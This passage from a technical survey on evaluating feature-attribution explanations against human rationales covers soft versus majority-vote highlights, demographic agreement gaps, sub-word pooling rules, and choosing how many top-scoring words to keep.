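In every case, the model's explanation was its attention weights, which three measures compared with human rationales. Token F1 and intersection-over-union (IOU) F1 use a yes-or-no reference, in which each word is either part of the human rationale or not. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, scores a whole ranking of words, much as average precision does. According to the appendix, its reference is the soft rationale. The appendix doesn't specify how annotators' choices were merged into the yes-or-no reference, or how AUPRC, which normally needs yes-or-no labels, was computed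 from shares such as 2/3.

The results for SRA were as follows. The two soft versions differ in the formula that penalizes departures from the vote shares.

| Highlights used in training | HateXplain: IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | HateBRXplain: IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | .539 | .651 | .753 | .716 | .745 | .831 |
| Union | .484 | .612 | .764 | .321 | .556 | .763 |
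| Random words | .557 | .635 | .681 | .373 | .535 | .694 |
| Soft, cross-entropy | .372 | .474 | .725 | .105 | .322 | .663 |
| Soft, KL divergence | .530 | .681 | .798 | .429 | .655 | .814 |

The table only partly supports the May abstract's conclusion that both hard and soft metrics favor softer representations. On HateXplain, the soft version with KL divergence has the highest token F1 and AUPRC. On HateBRXplain, however, the majority vote leads on all three measures, including AUPRC, where a soft version might be expected to win because the reference is the vote shares. On HateXplain, the choice between the two soft formulas also matters more than the choice between the majority vote and the better soft version.

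The results for MRP are no clearer. On HateXplain, its best soft version raised token F1 from .504 to .552, but AUPRC fell from .745 to .435. On HateBRXplain, the majority vote scored higher on token F1 and AUPRC and slightly lower on IOU F1. The abstract published in October no longer makes the general claim about hard and soft metrics. It now concludes that soft representations and intermediate ones, which include the union, better capture variation in labels and rationales.

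Some of the comparisons are also questionable. The majority-vote figures for HateXplain match, to three decimals, those that Kim and colleagues reported for MRP and Eilertsen and colleagues reported for SRA, so they probably came from those papers rather than from new runs. The SRA figures were averages over five random seeds, while the new experiments used one. Kim and colleagues also merged the highlights into yes-or-no labels, so their AUPRC of .745 was probably computed against a different reference from the .435 beside it.

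The row for random words is also odd, because a classifier trained to attend to random words should not have the highest IOU F1 on HateXplain. The random words may have come only from words that annotators had highlighted. The reference may also have changed along with the training material, in which case the rows are not comparable.

The definition of IOU F1 is also uncertain. The main text describes it with a threshold, such as an overlap of at least 50 per cent, but the appendix gives the formula $2 \cdot \text{IOU}/(1 + \text{IOU})$, which equals token F1 for any single text. The IOU F1 and token F1 columns differ, so the table probably uses the threshold.

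Soft training helped SRA, but not MRP, predict how annotators divided over the labels. With the best soft versions of SRA, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the predicted and actual shares coincide, fell from .180 to .118 on HateXplain and from .061 to .048 on HateBRXplain. With MRP, it rose from .125 to .139 on HateXplain and from .056 to at least .064 on HateBRXplain. SRA's soft versions had soft labels as well as soft rationales, so the labels alone might explain the improvement. SRA's explanations didn't become clearly more faithful. For SRA with KL divergence, comprehensiveness (the drop in the predicted class's probability when the rationale is removed) fell from .417 to .406 on HateXplain and from .454 to .388 on HateBRXplain.

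Which version is best often depends on the measure. Across the versions tested, the correlation between IOU F1 and AUPRC was 0.01 on HateXplain and 0.35 on HateBRXplain. People also disagree when they judge finished explanations. Five people rated the plausibility of one model's highlights for a sexist post about girls joining the Boy Scouts, and their ratings ranged from 1 to 4 on a five-point scale.

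### Agreement by age and ethnicity

Vote shares show how much annotators disagreed but not who disagreed. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) asked whether models agree more with some groups of people than with others. They recruited Black, Latino and White annotators through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and divided each ethnicity into people under 36 and over 37. The six resulting groups had 744 annotators in total after exclusions.

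The annotators worked on sentences or questions from three existing datasets:

- **DynaSent**: 480 sentences from reviews of products and services
- **SST-2**: 263 sentences from film reviews
- **CoS-E**: 500 multiple-choice questions that call for common sense

Each annotator chose a label for about ten texts and marked the evidence for it. For CoS-E, they followed the stricter instruction to consider removing each word. Since people who choose different labels naturally mark different words, the comparison used only texts that all six groups labeled the same way. This left 209 texts from DynaSent, 152 from SST-2 and 161 from CoS-E.

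Jakobsen and colleagues then fine-tuned 16 transformer models with fewer than half a billion parameters each. They computed attribution scores using LRP and attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers. Averaged over the models, token F1 with the human highlights was .29, and the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups was .054.

On the two sentiment datasets, the models agreed better with older annotators than with younger ones of the same ethnicity, except among White annotators on SST-2, where the reverse was true. On CoS-E, there were no large differences between groups. A model's agreement with a group's labels did not predict its agreement with that group's highlights, so comparing accuracy alone could miss such a gap.

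Larger models mostly agreed less with people. The correlation between size and token F1 was negative in five of the six combinations of dataset and attribution method, and significant in four of those. In the sixth, CoS-E with LRP, it was positive and significant. The gap between groups had no clear relation to size. The attribution methods may work less well on deeper networks, so these results don't show that larger models rely on less human-like evidence.

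It is also unclear how much the gap has to do with age or ethnicity. Only one person from each group annotated each text, so a difference between two groups on that text may just be a difference between two people. Averaging over many texts helps, but each SST-2 group had only 26 people. The 16 models aren't independent confirmations either, since all were compared with the same highlights. Even if the groups didn't really differ, chance would produce a gap between the highest and lowest of the six averages. If each average had a standard error of .02, the expected gap would be about .05.

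The length of the highlights is a more specific problem. Jakobsen and colleagues set *k* separately for each group, using the average share of words that its members had marked. These are the shares, in per cent:

| Dataset | Black, older / younger | Latino, older / younger | White, older / younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaSent | 33.7 / 32.5 | 31.5 / 29.8 | 34.7 / 29.1 |
| SST-2 | 32.1 / 25.1 | 30.7 / 27.8 | 29.1 / 32.7 |
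| CoS-E | 31.9 / 32.9 | 34.1 / 32.2 | 33.3 / 33.6 |

In all six comparisons on the sentiment datasets, the models agreed better with the age group that marked more words. The number of words marked therefore explains the whole pattern, including the exception of younger White annotators on SST-2. Jakobsen and colleagues instead suggest that this exception arises because the informal language of the film reviews suits younger people.

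Longer selections overlap more by chance. If people mark 30 per cent of the words and a model picks 30 per cent at random, the expected precision, recall and token F1 are all about .30. Random selection would therefore produce gaps of about .056 on DynaSent, .076 on SST-2 and .022 on CoS-E, or .051 on average, close to the reported .054. The average token F1 of .29 is also near the level of random selection. The groups may still really differ, but a fair test would have to correct for length.

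### Noise or information

The case for keeping disagreement depends on what causes it. Sometimes annotators misread a text, hurry, or forget to highlight a word, and keeping these mistakes in the reference makes the evaluation worse. Annotators' habits are also a problem. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* notes that some annotators are "lumpers" who tend to highlight a lot. The 1/3 share for *the* probably reflects this habit in C rather than a minority view.

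Eilertsen and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of errors in HateXplain. When they removed 335 test posts whose labels they thought inconsistent, their classifier's F1 for labels rose from 0.68 to 0.80. But they had found these posts by examining the model's predictions, so part of the improvement comes from how they chose the posts. They also admit that some of the disputed labels may reflect legitimate disagreement.

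Kurniawan and colleagues tested whether merging lawyers' highlights helps in training. They trained one model on the majority vote and another on each lawyer's highlights as a separate example. With BERT, the majority vote was clearly better for finding exact phrases, with an F1 of 18.2 against 11.8 per cent, while the word-level scores were about equal. With DeBERTaV3, a stronger model, the majority vote's lead on exact phrases shrank to 19.0 against 18.2 per cent, and the separate highlights did slightly better on words.

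On the other side, written explanations suggest that people can have different reasons for the same answer. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) had five annotators judge the same statements against a text and against an image. It compared 850 pairs of explanations for 170 statements on which the pattern of disagreement had changed between the text and the image. In 157 pairs, the annotator kept the label but gave a different reason. One would expect a careful annotator to do this because the evidence had changed, but the labels alone would not have revealed the different reason.

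Other recent work models individual annotators. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes a system that predicts both the label and the explanation a particular person would give. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) treats each annotator's way of explaining as a consistent pattern that a model can learn. If these patterns are stable, they are not random error, but they may still reflect an annotator's habits, such as highlighting whole phrases, rather than anything about the text.

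Researchers could separate these causes better by asking annotators to highlight the same texts again some weeks later. If annotators agree with their own earlier highlights no more than with each other's, most of the disagreement is noise. If they agree with their own much more, the differences between annotators are real, though they may concern either the evidence itself or only how much of a phrase to mark. Stricter instructions would reduce differences in how much to mark without forcing anyone to change their mind about the text.

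The case for keeping disagreement also depends on the subject. *Disagreeing Rationales* argues that a majority view of hate speech may silence the people best able to recognize its subtle forms. That is a serious reason to keep minority highlights in hate speech data, but a weaker one in tasks where the annotators' backgrounds have little to do with the answer. In either case, datasets should include each person's highlights separately, because researchers can compute a majority vote from them later but can't recover them from the vote.

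## Turning sub-word attribution scores into word scores

The annotators of the film review highlighted words, but the classifier receives *unforgettable* as three sub-word tokens, and a gradient-based method starts with 768 numbers for each token's embedding. Two steps reduce these 2,304 numbers to one score for the word. The first reduces each token's numbers to a token score. The second, called pooling, combines the token scores into a word score. Papers often use "aggregation" for both steps, and some call a token's embedding a "word embedding", so readers can easily mistake a finding about one step for one about the other.

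### From an embedding to a token score

Let $u_{jk}$ be the attribution to entry $k$ of token $j$'s embedding, which has $d$ entries. Two common reductions are the mean and the L2 norm:

$$s_j^{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k} u_{jk}, \qquad s_j^{L2} = \sqrt{\sum_{k} u_{jk}^2}$$

The mean keeps the sign, and for Gradient×Input it ranks tokens in the same order as the sum of the products, because each sum is divided by the same $d$. The L2 norm is never negative, and large entries raise it whatever their signs. A token with entries 3, −3 and 0 has a mean of 0 and a norm of 4.2, while one with entries 1, 1 and 1 has a mean of 1 and a norm of 1.7, so the two reductions rank them in opposite orders.

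Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared the two on three BERT classifiers for natural language inference. They measured agreement with the e-SNLI highlights by average precision, which scores a whole ranking and is high when gold words come first. These are the results for explanations of the top prediction:

| Attribution method | Mean | L2 norm |
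|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | .395 | .651 |
| Integrated Gradients | .473 | .633 |
| Guided Backpropagation | .413 | .653 |
| Saliency | .653 | .653 |
| Embedding alone | .230 | .437 |

Saliency takes the absolute value of every entry in the gradient before the reduction, so no signs can cancel and the two columns agree. Guided Backpropagation changes the gradient only at ReLU units, which BERT's layers do not use. That is presumably why its L2 figure equals Saliency's, so its row adds little independent evidence. With the L2 norm, the four gradient-based methods are within 0.02 of each other. The reduction therefore mattered much more than the method, but a paper that says only "Gradient×Input" does not specify which reduction it used.

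The last row uses the token's embedding as the explanation, without a gradient, so the scores do not depend on what the classifier predicted. The L2 version still agrees with people better than Gradient×Input with the mean does, and better than LIME (.407). Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* that an embedding's norm mostly reflects properties of the word out of context, such as its frequency. People seldom highlight the most common words, so a score that partly tracks frequency can look plausible without explaining the classifier's prediction.

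The same caution applies to Zaman and Belinkov's second test, which rests on the idea that a faithful explanation should give similar scores to a sentence and its translation. They fine-tuned two multilingual models and compared the scores of English words with those of the matching words in Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. For Gradient×Input, the average rank correlation was 0.06 using the mean and 0.72 using the L2 norm. But the L2 norm of the embedding alone reached 0.70, so most of that consistency could come from the words rather than from the model's decision. When they instead measured faithfulness by removing words, comprehensiveness was similar for the two reductions, at 0.29 with the mean and 0.31 with the L2 norm.

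Zaman and Belinkov then used Saliency with the L2 norm to highlight words in an English inference dataset, and transferred the highlights to 14 other languages by word alignment. People who corrected 30 examples in each of four languages mostly agreed with the highlights, with F1 ranging from 0.68 in Arabic to 0.85 in Russian. But the dataset is a poor substitute for human rationales in a plausibility test, because the English highlights were derived from this method's own scores, so the method gets a perfect 1.0 on them.

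Ye and colleagues tested attribution scores on six larger language models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt contained at least ten examples, only one of which settled which rule to follow, and they checked whether the scores picked out that example. The gradient's L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values of its entries, often did better than Gradient×Input reduced by a dot product. But Gradient×Input also multiplies the gradient by the embedding, so the handling of signs is only one possible reason for the difference.

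### Four pooling rules

Suppose a word has $n$ tokens with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$. Its score is then one of the following:

$$\text{sum: } \sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t \qquad \text{mean: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t \qquad \text{max: } \max_t s_t \qquad \text{first piece: } s_1$$

A word that the tokeniser keeps whole gets the same score from all four. In the film review, only *unforgettable* and *cinematography* are split, but that is enough to produce three different selections at $k = 3$:

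| Rule | unforgettable | warm | cinematography | but | Top three, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | .30 | .18 | .17 | .12 | unforgettable, warm, cinematography |
| Max | .20 | .18 | .09 | .12 | unforgettable, warm, but |
| Mean | .10 | .18 | .085 | .12 | warm, but, unforgettable |
| First piece | .05 | .18 | .09 | .12 | warm, but, cinematography |

The sum recovers the whole gold rationale and each of the others misses one word, though the classifier and its token scores are the same throughout. (Max and mean select the same three words, but in a different order, which matters for measures that use the full ranking.)

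Summing assumes that a word contributes what its pieces contribute together. This suits Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LRP, whose scores add up to the output or to a change in it. The token scores in the film review total .61. Summing keeps this total, while taking the max lowers it to .43 and taking the mean lowers it to about .33. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) sums SHAP values within each word to preserve additivity, and *TopEx* (Havaldar, Stein and colleagues, 2023) does the same before grouping words into topics.

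Even so, the sum may differ from the score the method would have given the whole word. In the phrase *not overrated*, for example, *overrated* might be split into *over* and *rated*, and the output might rise by 1 only when all three tokens are present. Each token then has a Shapley value of one third, so *overrated* gets two thirds and *not* gets one third. If the calculation treated *overrated* as one unit, each word would get one half, so splitting the word increases its share of the credit.

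A real example comes from *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a method that tracks each token's contribution forward through a language model. *Catal* scores 6.16 and *onia* 1.27, but *Catalonia* as a single unit scores 6.38. None of the pooling rules gives that number, because the sum is 7.43, the mean is 3.72, and max and first piece are both 6.16. The method uses a softmax to divide each neuron's output among the tokens, so merging two tokens changes every token's share.

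The sum has a more general problem with scores that cannot be negative, such as gradient norms and attention weights. Every token then gets something, so a rare name cut into five tokens can outrank *warm* through the number of its pieces alone. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, a framework for explaining models that read scanned documents, correct for this by dividing by size. They first add up all the individual scores in a group $G_k$, which may be a word or a patch of the image, and then scale the total:

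$$a_k = w_k \sum_{i \in G_k} a_i, \qquad w_k = \frac{\text{size of the smallest group}}{\text{size of } G_k}$$

A one-token word has 768 embedding entries, and a 16-by-16-pixel image patch with three color channels has 768 values, so both keep their full score. The total score of a word with $n$ tokens is divided by $n$. For text alone, this is mean pooling, which lowers the score of *unforgettable* from .30 to .10. The correction makes more sense in a document model, where words are compared with image patches, than in the film review. Saifullah and colleagues judge explanations by faithfulness, robustness and complexity, not by agreement with people.

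Taking the mean treats the pieces' scores as several measurements of one word's importance. *More Than Words* (2021) averaged the scores before showing highlighted texts to people, who would otherwise have seen *ailments* cut into *ai*, *lm* and *ents*. The drawback is that weak pieces dilute a strong one. Most of the evidence in *unforgettable* is in *forget*, and averaging it with the two weak pieces beside it puts the word's score below that of *but*.

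*A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles* (2022), which compares model scores with annotations and eye-tracking, averages Integrated Gradients scores over the tokens in a region of text but sums surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability. Summing is right for surprisal because the tokens' surprisals add up to the surprisal of the whole region. Integrated Gradients scores are also additive, which favors summing them too, unless the aim is to compare regions per token.

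Max-pooling gives a word the score of its highest-scoring token. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022), Eberle and colleagues, and *Learning to Explain* all use this rule. It is convenient because it works for any kind of score and does not add up the scores of weak tokens. But a word with two moderate tokens scores no higher than a word with one, so *cinematography* gets .09 although its tokens together contribute .17.

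First-piece pooling assumes that the start of a word can stand for the rest. This is often wrong in languages that put decisive information in suffixes. In Turkish, *sevmedim* means "I didn't like it", but its first piece, *sev*, means "like", and the negation is the *me* in the middle. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) reports strong attributions to negation morphemes and describes suffixes that shift the decision after the stem has supplied the general meaning. First-piece pooling would discard the scores for these later pieces.

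A similar shortcut can be used for the output. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) explains a language model's next-word prediction, and if that word has several tokens, it explains only the first. This determines which output to explain but does not determine how to pool the input tokens' scores.

The rules also respond differently to noise. If the token scores were independent random numbers with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the sum for a three-token word would have a standard deviation of 1.7, and the mean would have one of 0.6. The maximum would average 0.85, while the first token's score would be distributed like that of an unsplit word. Noise therefore moves split words toward both ends of the ranking under the sum, toward the middle under the mean, and toward the top under the maximum. The sum seems the best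 default for signed scores that add up to the output. No rule has an equally good argument for norms and attention weights, but the maximum at least doesn't raise a word's score for each additional weak piece.

### When negative scores should count

All four rules above leave out *drags*, even though its score of −.25 is the largest of any token in absolute value. If a researcher takes absolute values first, all four select it. The sum then selects *unforgettable*, *drags* and *warm*, and the max selects the same words but ranks *drags* first. The mean and the first piece select *drags*, *warm* and *but*, only one of which is a gold word.

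The choice between signed scores and absolute values depends on what the annotators marked. A, B and C highlighted evidence that the review is positive, and *drags* is evidence that it is not, so a fair comparison should use signed scores. If the instructions had asked for every word that matters to the decision, a careful annotator would have marked *drags* too, and absolute values would be the better match. Absolute values also suit questions about influence in general, such as whether a person's name raises or lowers a classifier's score.

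When a word's pieces have scores of opposite signs, the word's score depends on whether absolute values are taken before or after summing. Suppose the pieces of *unwatchable*, in another review, have scores of −.30, .10 and .05 for the positive class. Summing gives −.15, or .15 if the absolute value is taken afterward, while taking absolute values first gives .45. Signed max-pooling gives .10, which turns fairly strong evidence against the label into mild support for it. Havaldar and colleagues sum the signed scores of a word's tokens, then take absolute values when they combine the word's occurrences across many texts. They also describe a version that takes absolute values only after adding up the scores for each topic, so that the scores within one text still sum to the model's output.

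The question does not arise for gradient norms and L2 reductions, because the first reduction has already removed the sign. The removal of the sign may explain much of what Zaman and Belinkov found. LIME, Occlusion and Shapley sampling remove whole units, so they need no reduction over embedding entries, yet their average precision was only .41 to .55, similar to that of the gradient methods with a signed mean. All the gradient methods without signs scored between .63 and .65. The results therefore fit a difference between signed and unsigned scores at least as well as a difference between mean and L2. Absolute values of the Occlusion scores would help to separate these explanations, but the comparison does not include them. Sampling noise may also have contributed, since LIME used only 50 altered versions of each text.

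It is unclear why ignoring the sign helps on e-SNLI, where annotators justified a given label. One possible explanation is that evidence in inference often lies in a pair of words, such as *sleeping* in one sentence and *running* in the other. A method that splits the pair's effect between the two words may give one of them a negative score, even though both are part of the reason for the label. Sentiment words act more independently, so the result may not hold for film reviews.

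Signed scores must also refer to the class that the annotators explained. If the classifier wrongly labels the film review negative and the method explains that prediction, *drags* will probably be at the top and *unforgettable* near the bottom. *Learning to Explain* avoids this by evaluating only texts that the classifier labels correctly. The alternative is to explain the gold label on every text, which keeps the misclassified texts in the sample, but their scores then explain a class that the classifier didn't predict.

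### Matching tokens to words

Before pooling scores, a program has to match each token to its word. The safest way is to use character offsets, the start and end positions of each token in the original text. In the film review, *cinematography* covers characters 23 to 37, counting from 0 and leaving out the end position. The token *cinema* covers 23 to 29 and *tography* covers 29 to 37, so both belong to that word. The two occurrences of *the* have different offsets, so they stay separate. Some tokenisers include the preceding space in a token's span, so testing for overlap is better than requiring the token to lie wholly inside the word. Eilertsen and colleagues use offsets in the other direction, to map highlighted stretches of characters to tokens.

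The alternative is to rebuild words using the markers that tokenisers add to show where a word begins or continues. *Explaining News Bias Detection* does this and then has to repair strings such as "tuesdayquoting" and "nationalismfueled", where two words have run together. Its repairs are heuristic, and one of them reduces "dmnboasted" to "boasted". Such errors matter more when comparing scores with human rationales than when visualising them, because a merged word matches none of the words that annotators saw.

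BERT and similar models also add special tokens to mark the beginning of the text and the boundaries between sentences. These tokens can have large scores, but annotators can't highlight them, so researchers drop them before ranking the words. The remaining word scores then no longer add up to the full total. Zaman and Belinkov avoid this problem for Integrated Gradients by using a baseline that replaces every ordinary token with padding but keeps the special tokens. Because the special tokens are the same in the input and the baseline, their scores are zero.

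The treatment of punctuation can also change word scores. If the film review ended with a full stop, splitting at spaces would make the last word *warm.*, while the tokeniser would produce *warm* and a separate full stop. If the full stop scored 0, the mean for that word would fall from .18 to .09, while the sum and the maximum would stay the same. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) excludes punctuation tokens because they could make word scores less faithful to the meaning of the text. But an exclamation mark may be evidence of sentiment, so it makes sense to treat punctuation as a separate word where annotators could highlight it separately.

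A standard BERT model reads at most 512 tokens, so any words past that limit have no scores, although annotators may have highlighted them. Eilertsen and colleagues cut the highlights at the same point as the text. This is fair to the attribution method, which cannot score words the classifier never received, but it hides that the classifier missed some of the evidence. If those words stay in the reference, they count as misses, and the comparison then evaluates the whole system rather than the attribution method alone. Programs also add padding tokens to short texts to reach a fixed length. These have to be removed too, because a padding token with a score of 0 would otherwise rank above *drags*.

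### Scoring whole words from the start

Perturbation-based methods can avoid pooling by removing whole words. This also avoids some of the strange inputs that removing single tokens creates. Without its first token, *unforgettable* becomes *forgettable*, so a token-level method may give *un* nearly all the credit for the word. Removing whole words also takes less computation. An exact Shapley calculation for the film review needs eight times as many subsets for its thirteen tokens as for its ten words.

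Some evidence from speech suggests that perturbing whole words is also more reliable than pooling finer scores. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) compared scores computed under different conditions, such as different representations of the same audio. Pooling fine-grained scores into words was expected to smooth out small variations, but agreement between conditions stayed below about 0.6. Perturbing segments that matched whole words gave much more reliable scores. Sound is cut far more finely than text, so the advantage is probably smaller for text.

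Removing whole words still requires choosing what to leave in their place. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) compared deleting words with replacing them with a mask symbol, using models that return probabilities over fixed options without generating text. On e-SNLI, deleting the words that SHAP ranked highest lowered the predicted class's probability by an average of 0.66, while masking them lowered it by 0.58. For randomly chosen words, deletion lowered it by 0.20 and masking by 0.30. The mask symbol itself seems to affect the model's prediction, which makes important and unimportant words harder to tell apart.

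Whole words can also be too coarse a unit. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) shows examples in which gradient-based methods often pick out fragments of words, while LIME, which works on whole words, misses parts of compound slurs. LIME's rankings were either nearly uncorrelated or negatively correlated with those of the other methods. The paper attributes this to LIME's word-level scores, but LIME also calculates scores differently from the other methods.

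### Projecting the highlights onto tokens

A researcher can also move the highlights down to tokens instead of moving the scores up to words. *Learning to Explain* does this in training by giving the label "important" to every token of a word that people marked. This is natural for a model that makes a prediction for each token, but it gives long words more weight. In the film review, the three gold words become six tokens. *Unforgettable* accounts for three of them and *warm* for only one, although the annotators made one decision about each word.

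The same weights affect evaluation. With $k = 6$, the model's highest-scoring tokens are *forget*, *warm*, *but*, *cinema*, *tography* and either *un* or *table*, which are tied. Five of the six are in the reference, compared with two of three words under max-pooling. Part of this improvement comes from the change of unit. The gold rationale covers 46 per cent of the tokens but 30 per cent of the words, so a random selection of the right size would also do better on tokens.

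The gold rationale also changes with the tokeniser. A classifier that splits *unforgettable* into two pieces has a different gold rationale from one that splits it into three, so their scores are not comparable even on the same text. Giving each token a weight of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens in its word, would make words count equally again in both training and evaluation. It is simpler to train on tokens and evaluate on words, as *Learning to Explain* does.

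### How much the pooling rule matters

No published experiment appears to have measured how much the choice between sum, mean, max and first piece changes agreement with people. The large differences Zaman and Belinkov report concern how the values within an embedding are reduced. Delaunay comes closest, comparing the removal of whole words with the removal of sub-word tokens. On 100 inputs and a 0.8-billion-parameter model, comprehensiveness and sufficiency each differed by no more than 0.03 between the two levels for every method. Delaunay takes this as evidence that working with words preserves faithfulness. But the test did not pool any token scores, and it compared human highlights with the word-level scores only.

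The effect could be small in plain English, where tokenisers keep most common words whole. It is probably larger for medical terms, misspelled slurs and languages with long words. Gold words may also be split more often than other words, since people rarely highlight *the* or *is*. If so, summing non-negative scores would raise agreement whether or not the classifier relied on the words people chose.

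The experiment would take little compute, because all four rules can use the same token scores without running the classifier again. It would need a control that ranks words only by their number of tokens. In the film review, that control ranks *unforgettable* first and *cinematography* second, which are two of the three gold words, without using any attribution scores.

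## Choosing how many top-scoring words to keep

Once every word of the film review has a score, the remaining choice is how many of the highest-scoring words to keep. With max-pooled scores and the majority-vote rationale (*cinematography*, *unforgettable* and *warm*), the result depends on *k* as follows:

| *k* | Word added | Precision | Recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unforgettable | 1.00 | .33 | .50 |
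| 2 | warm | 1.00 | .67 | .80 |
| 3 | but | .67 | .67 | .67 |
| 4 | cinematography | .75 | 1.00 | .86 |
| 5 | plot | .60 | 1.00 | .75 |

F1 rises and falls as more words are kept because *but* outranks *cinematography*. With the same classifier and attribution scores, keeping three words gives an F1 of .67 and keeping four gives .86. Jakobsen and colleagues list this dependence on the selection rule as a limitation of their comparison.

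Researchers set *k* in several ways. In the formulas below, $n$ is the number of words in the text, $g$ is the number of words in its gold rationale, and $s_i$ is the score of word $i$.

| Rule | Formula for *k* | *k* for the film review | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| This text's gold length | $g$ | 3 | .67 |
| The dataset's average gold length | $\bar{g}$ | 3, if the average is 3 | .67 |
| Text length times average density $d$ | $d \cdot n$, rounded | 3, if $d$ is .296 | .67 |
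| A fixed number | a constant | 5, for example | .75 |
| A score threshold $\theta$ | number of words with $s_i > \theta$ | 3, if $\theta$ is .1 | .67 |
| Largest effect on the output | see below | 2, with a cap of 20 per cent | .80 |
| Peaks in the scores | see below | 3 or 4 | .67 or .86 |

### The length of the gold rationale

The usual practice is to set $k$ to $g$, as Eberle and colleagues do. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) does the same for token F1 and intersection over union.

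Under this rule, precision, recall and F1 are the same number. If $h$ of the selected words are gold, then

$$P = \frac{h}{k}, \qquad R = \frac{h}{g}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2h}{k+g}$$

and all three equal $h/g$ when $k = g$. A paper that reports all three has reported one result three times. Intersection over union adds little, because for a single text it is $h/(2g-h)$, which also depends only on $h$ and $g$.

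The rule fixes the number of words at the right value, so it tests only how the scores rank the words. Suppose a second classifier relied almost entirely on *unforgettable*, which scored .90, while *warm* scored .02, *cinematography* .01 and every other word 0. Its top three words are the gold rationale, so its F1 is 1.00. The original classifier's F1 is .67, although it relies much more on *warm* and *cinematography*.

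The choice of *k* also depends on how the researcher merged the highlights. The intersection has one word, so *k* is 1 and the film review's F1 is 1.00. The union has six words, five of which are in the model's top six, so F1 is 0.83. The majority vote gives the lowest F1 of the three.

Gold length is a reasonable choice for comparing how several attribution methods rank words in annotated texts. It can't show whether a classifier relies on as many words as people do, and it doesn't work on new texts, where nobody knows $g$.

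### Averages, densities and fixed numbers

In ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues set *k* to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset, but only for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, their two tests of faithfulness. Because this requires choosing a *k*, they also averaged both measures over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens. To compare scores with human rationales, they used a ranking measure that doesn't require *k*.

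An average is the wrong length for most individual texts, and this limits F1 even for a perfect ranking:

$$F_{\max} = \frac{2\min(k, g)}{k+g}$$

In e-SNLI, people highlighted 4 words on average, with a standard deviation of 3. With *k* = 4, the highest possible F1 is .40 for a text with one highlighted word and .73 for a text with seven.

*Learning to Explain* shows that using an average to decide how many words to keep can work very badly. Its trained model outputs a probability that each token is important and keeps those above .5, while the dozen or so existing methods in the comparison must keep the dataset's average number of important tokens. For CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, that average was 15. It was calculated from training sentences annotated by a language model, whereas people annotated the test sentences.

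The precision and recall figures suggest that 15 was far too many. Dividing precision by recall gives $P/R = g/k$, the ratio of the gold rationale's length to the selection's. On CoLA, five of the attribution methods had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of about .21, so they selected more than four times as many words as people did, probably the whole sentence in most cases. Their F1 was about .355. The best existing method scored .356, hardly better than highlighting everything. The trained model scored .468, but much of its lead may come from being free to select fewer words. On HateXplain, *k* = 9 was too small. Raw attention weights had a precision of .54 and a recall of .27, so the gold rationales were about twice as long as the selections.

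Setting *k* to the text's length multiplied by the average rationale density lets it grow with the text. Jakobsen and colleagues used this rule, following *A Fine-grained Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Neural NLP* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2022). The average densities were 29.6 per cent for SST-2, 31.9 per cent for DynaSent and 33.0 per cent for CoS-E, though each demographic group had its own figure. The product is seldom a whole number. For the ten-word film review, the SST-2 density gives 2.96. Rounding this to 3 gives an F1 of .67, while dropping the decimals to get 2 gives .80. Using the thirteen sub-word tokens as the length would give 3.8 instead of 2.96.

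The density also depends on how researchers collected the rationales. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* reports 46 per cent for SST, whose rationales it derived from sentiment labels on phrases rather than from direct highlighting. It also reports 41 per cent for AURC-8, a dataset of arguments, 21 per cent for e-SNLI and 19 per cent for HateXplain. A density measured on short texts does not apply to long ones. The full-length movie reviews in ERASER average 774 tokens, and the original highlights cover less than a tenth of the text. The SST-2 density would select about 229 tokens from such a review, at least three times as many as people marked.

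Even matching the density of the human rationales doesn't necessarily give the highest F1. In *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to highlight the words that support the answer to a fill-in-the-blank sentence. For questions about grammar and word meaning, the human rationales covered about 30 per cent of the text, but the F1 of a RoBERTa model's attention weights was highest when the selection covered about 50 per cent.

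Because of how F1 is calculated, adding a word raises the expected F1 if the word's probability of being gold is greater than half the current F1. At the human length, F1 was a little under .40 in these tests, so adding any word with about a one-in-five chance of being gold would raise the expected score. A researcher who tunes *k* to maximize F1 will therefore tend to select too many words when the ranking is poor, and the higher score won't mean that the explanation is more like a person's.

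Other studies keep a fixed number of words. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, list earlier papers that used 1 and 2, 5 and 10, 6, or 11, the last being a quarter of the average sentence length. Values of 1 and 2 made sense in the study that used them, because its aim was to find specific shortcut cues. A fixed number can keep one word and drop another with nearly the same score, or include words with hardly any influence.

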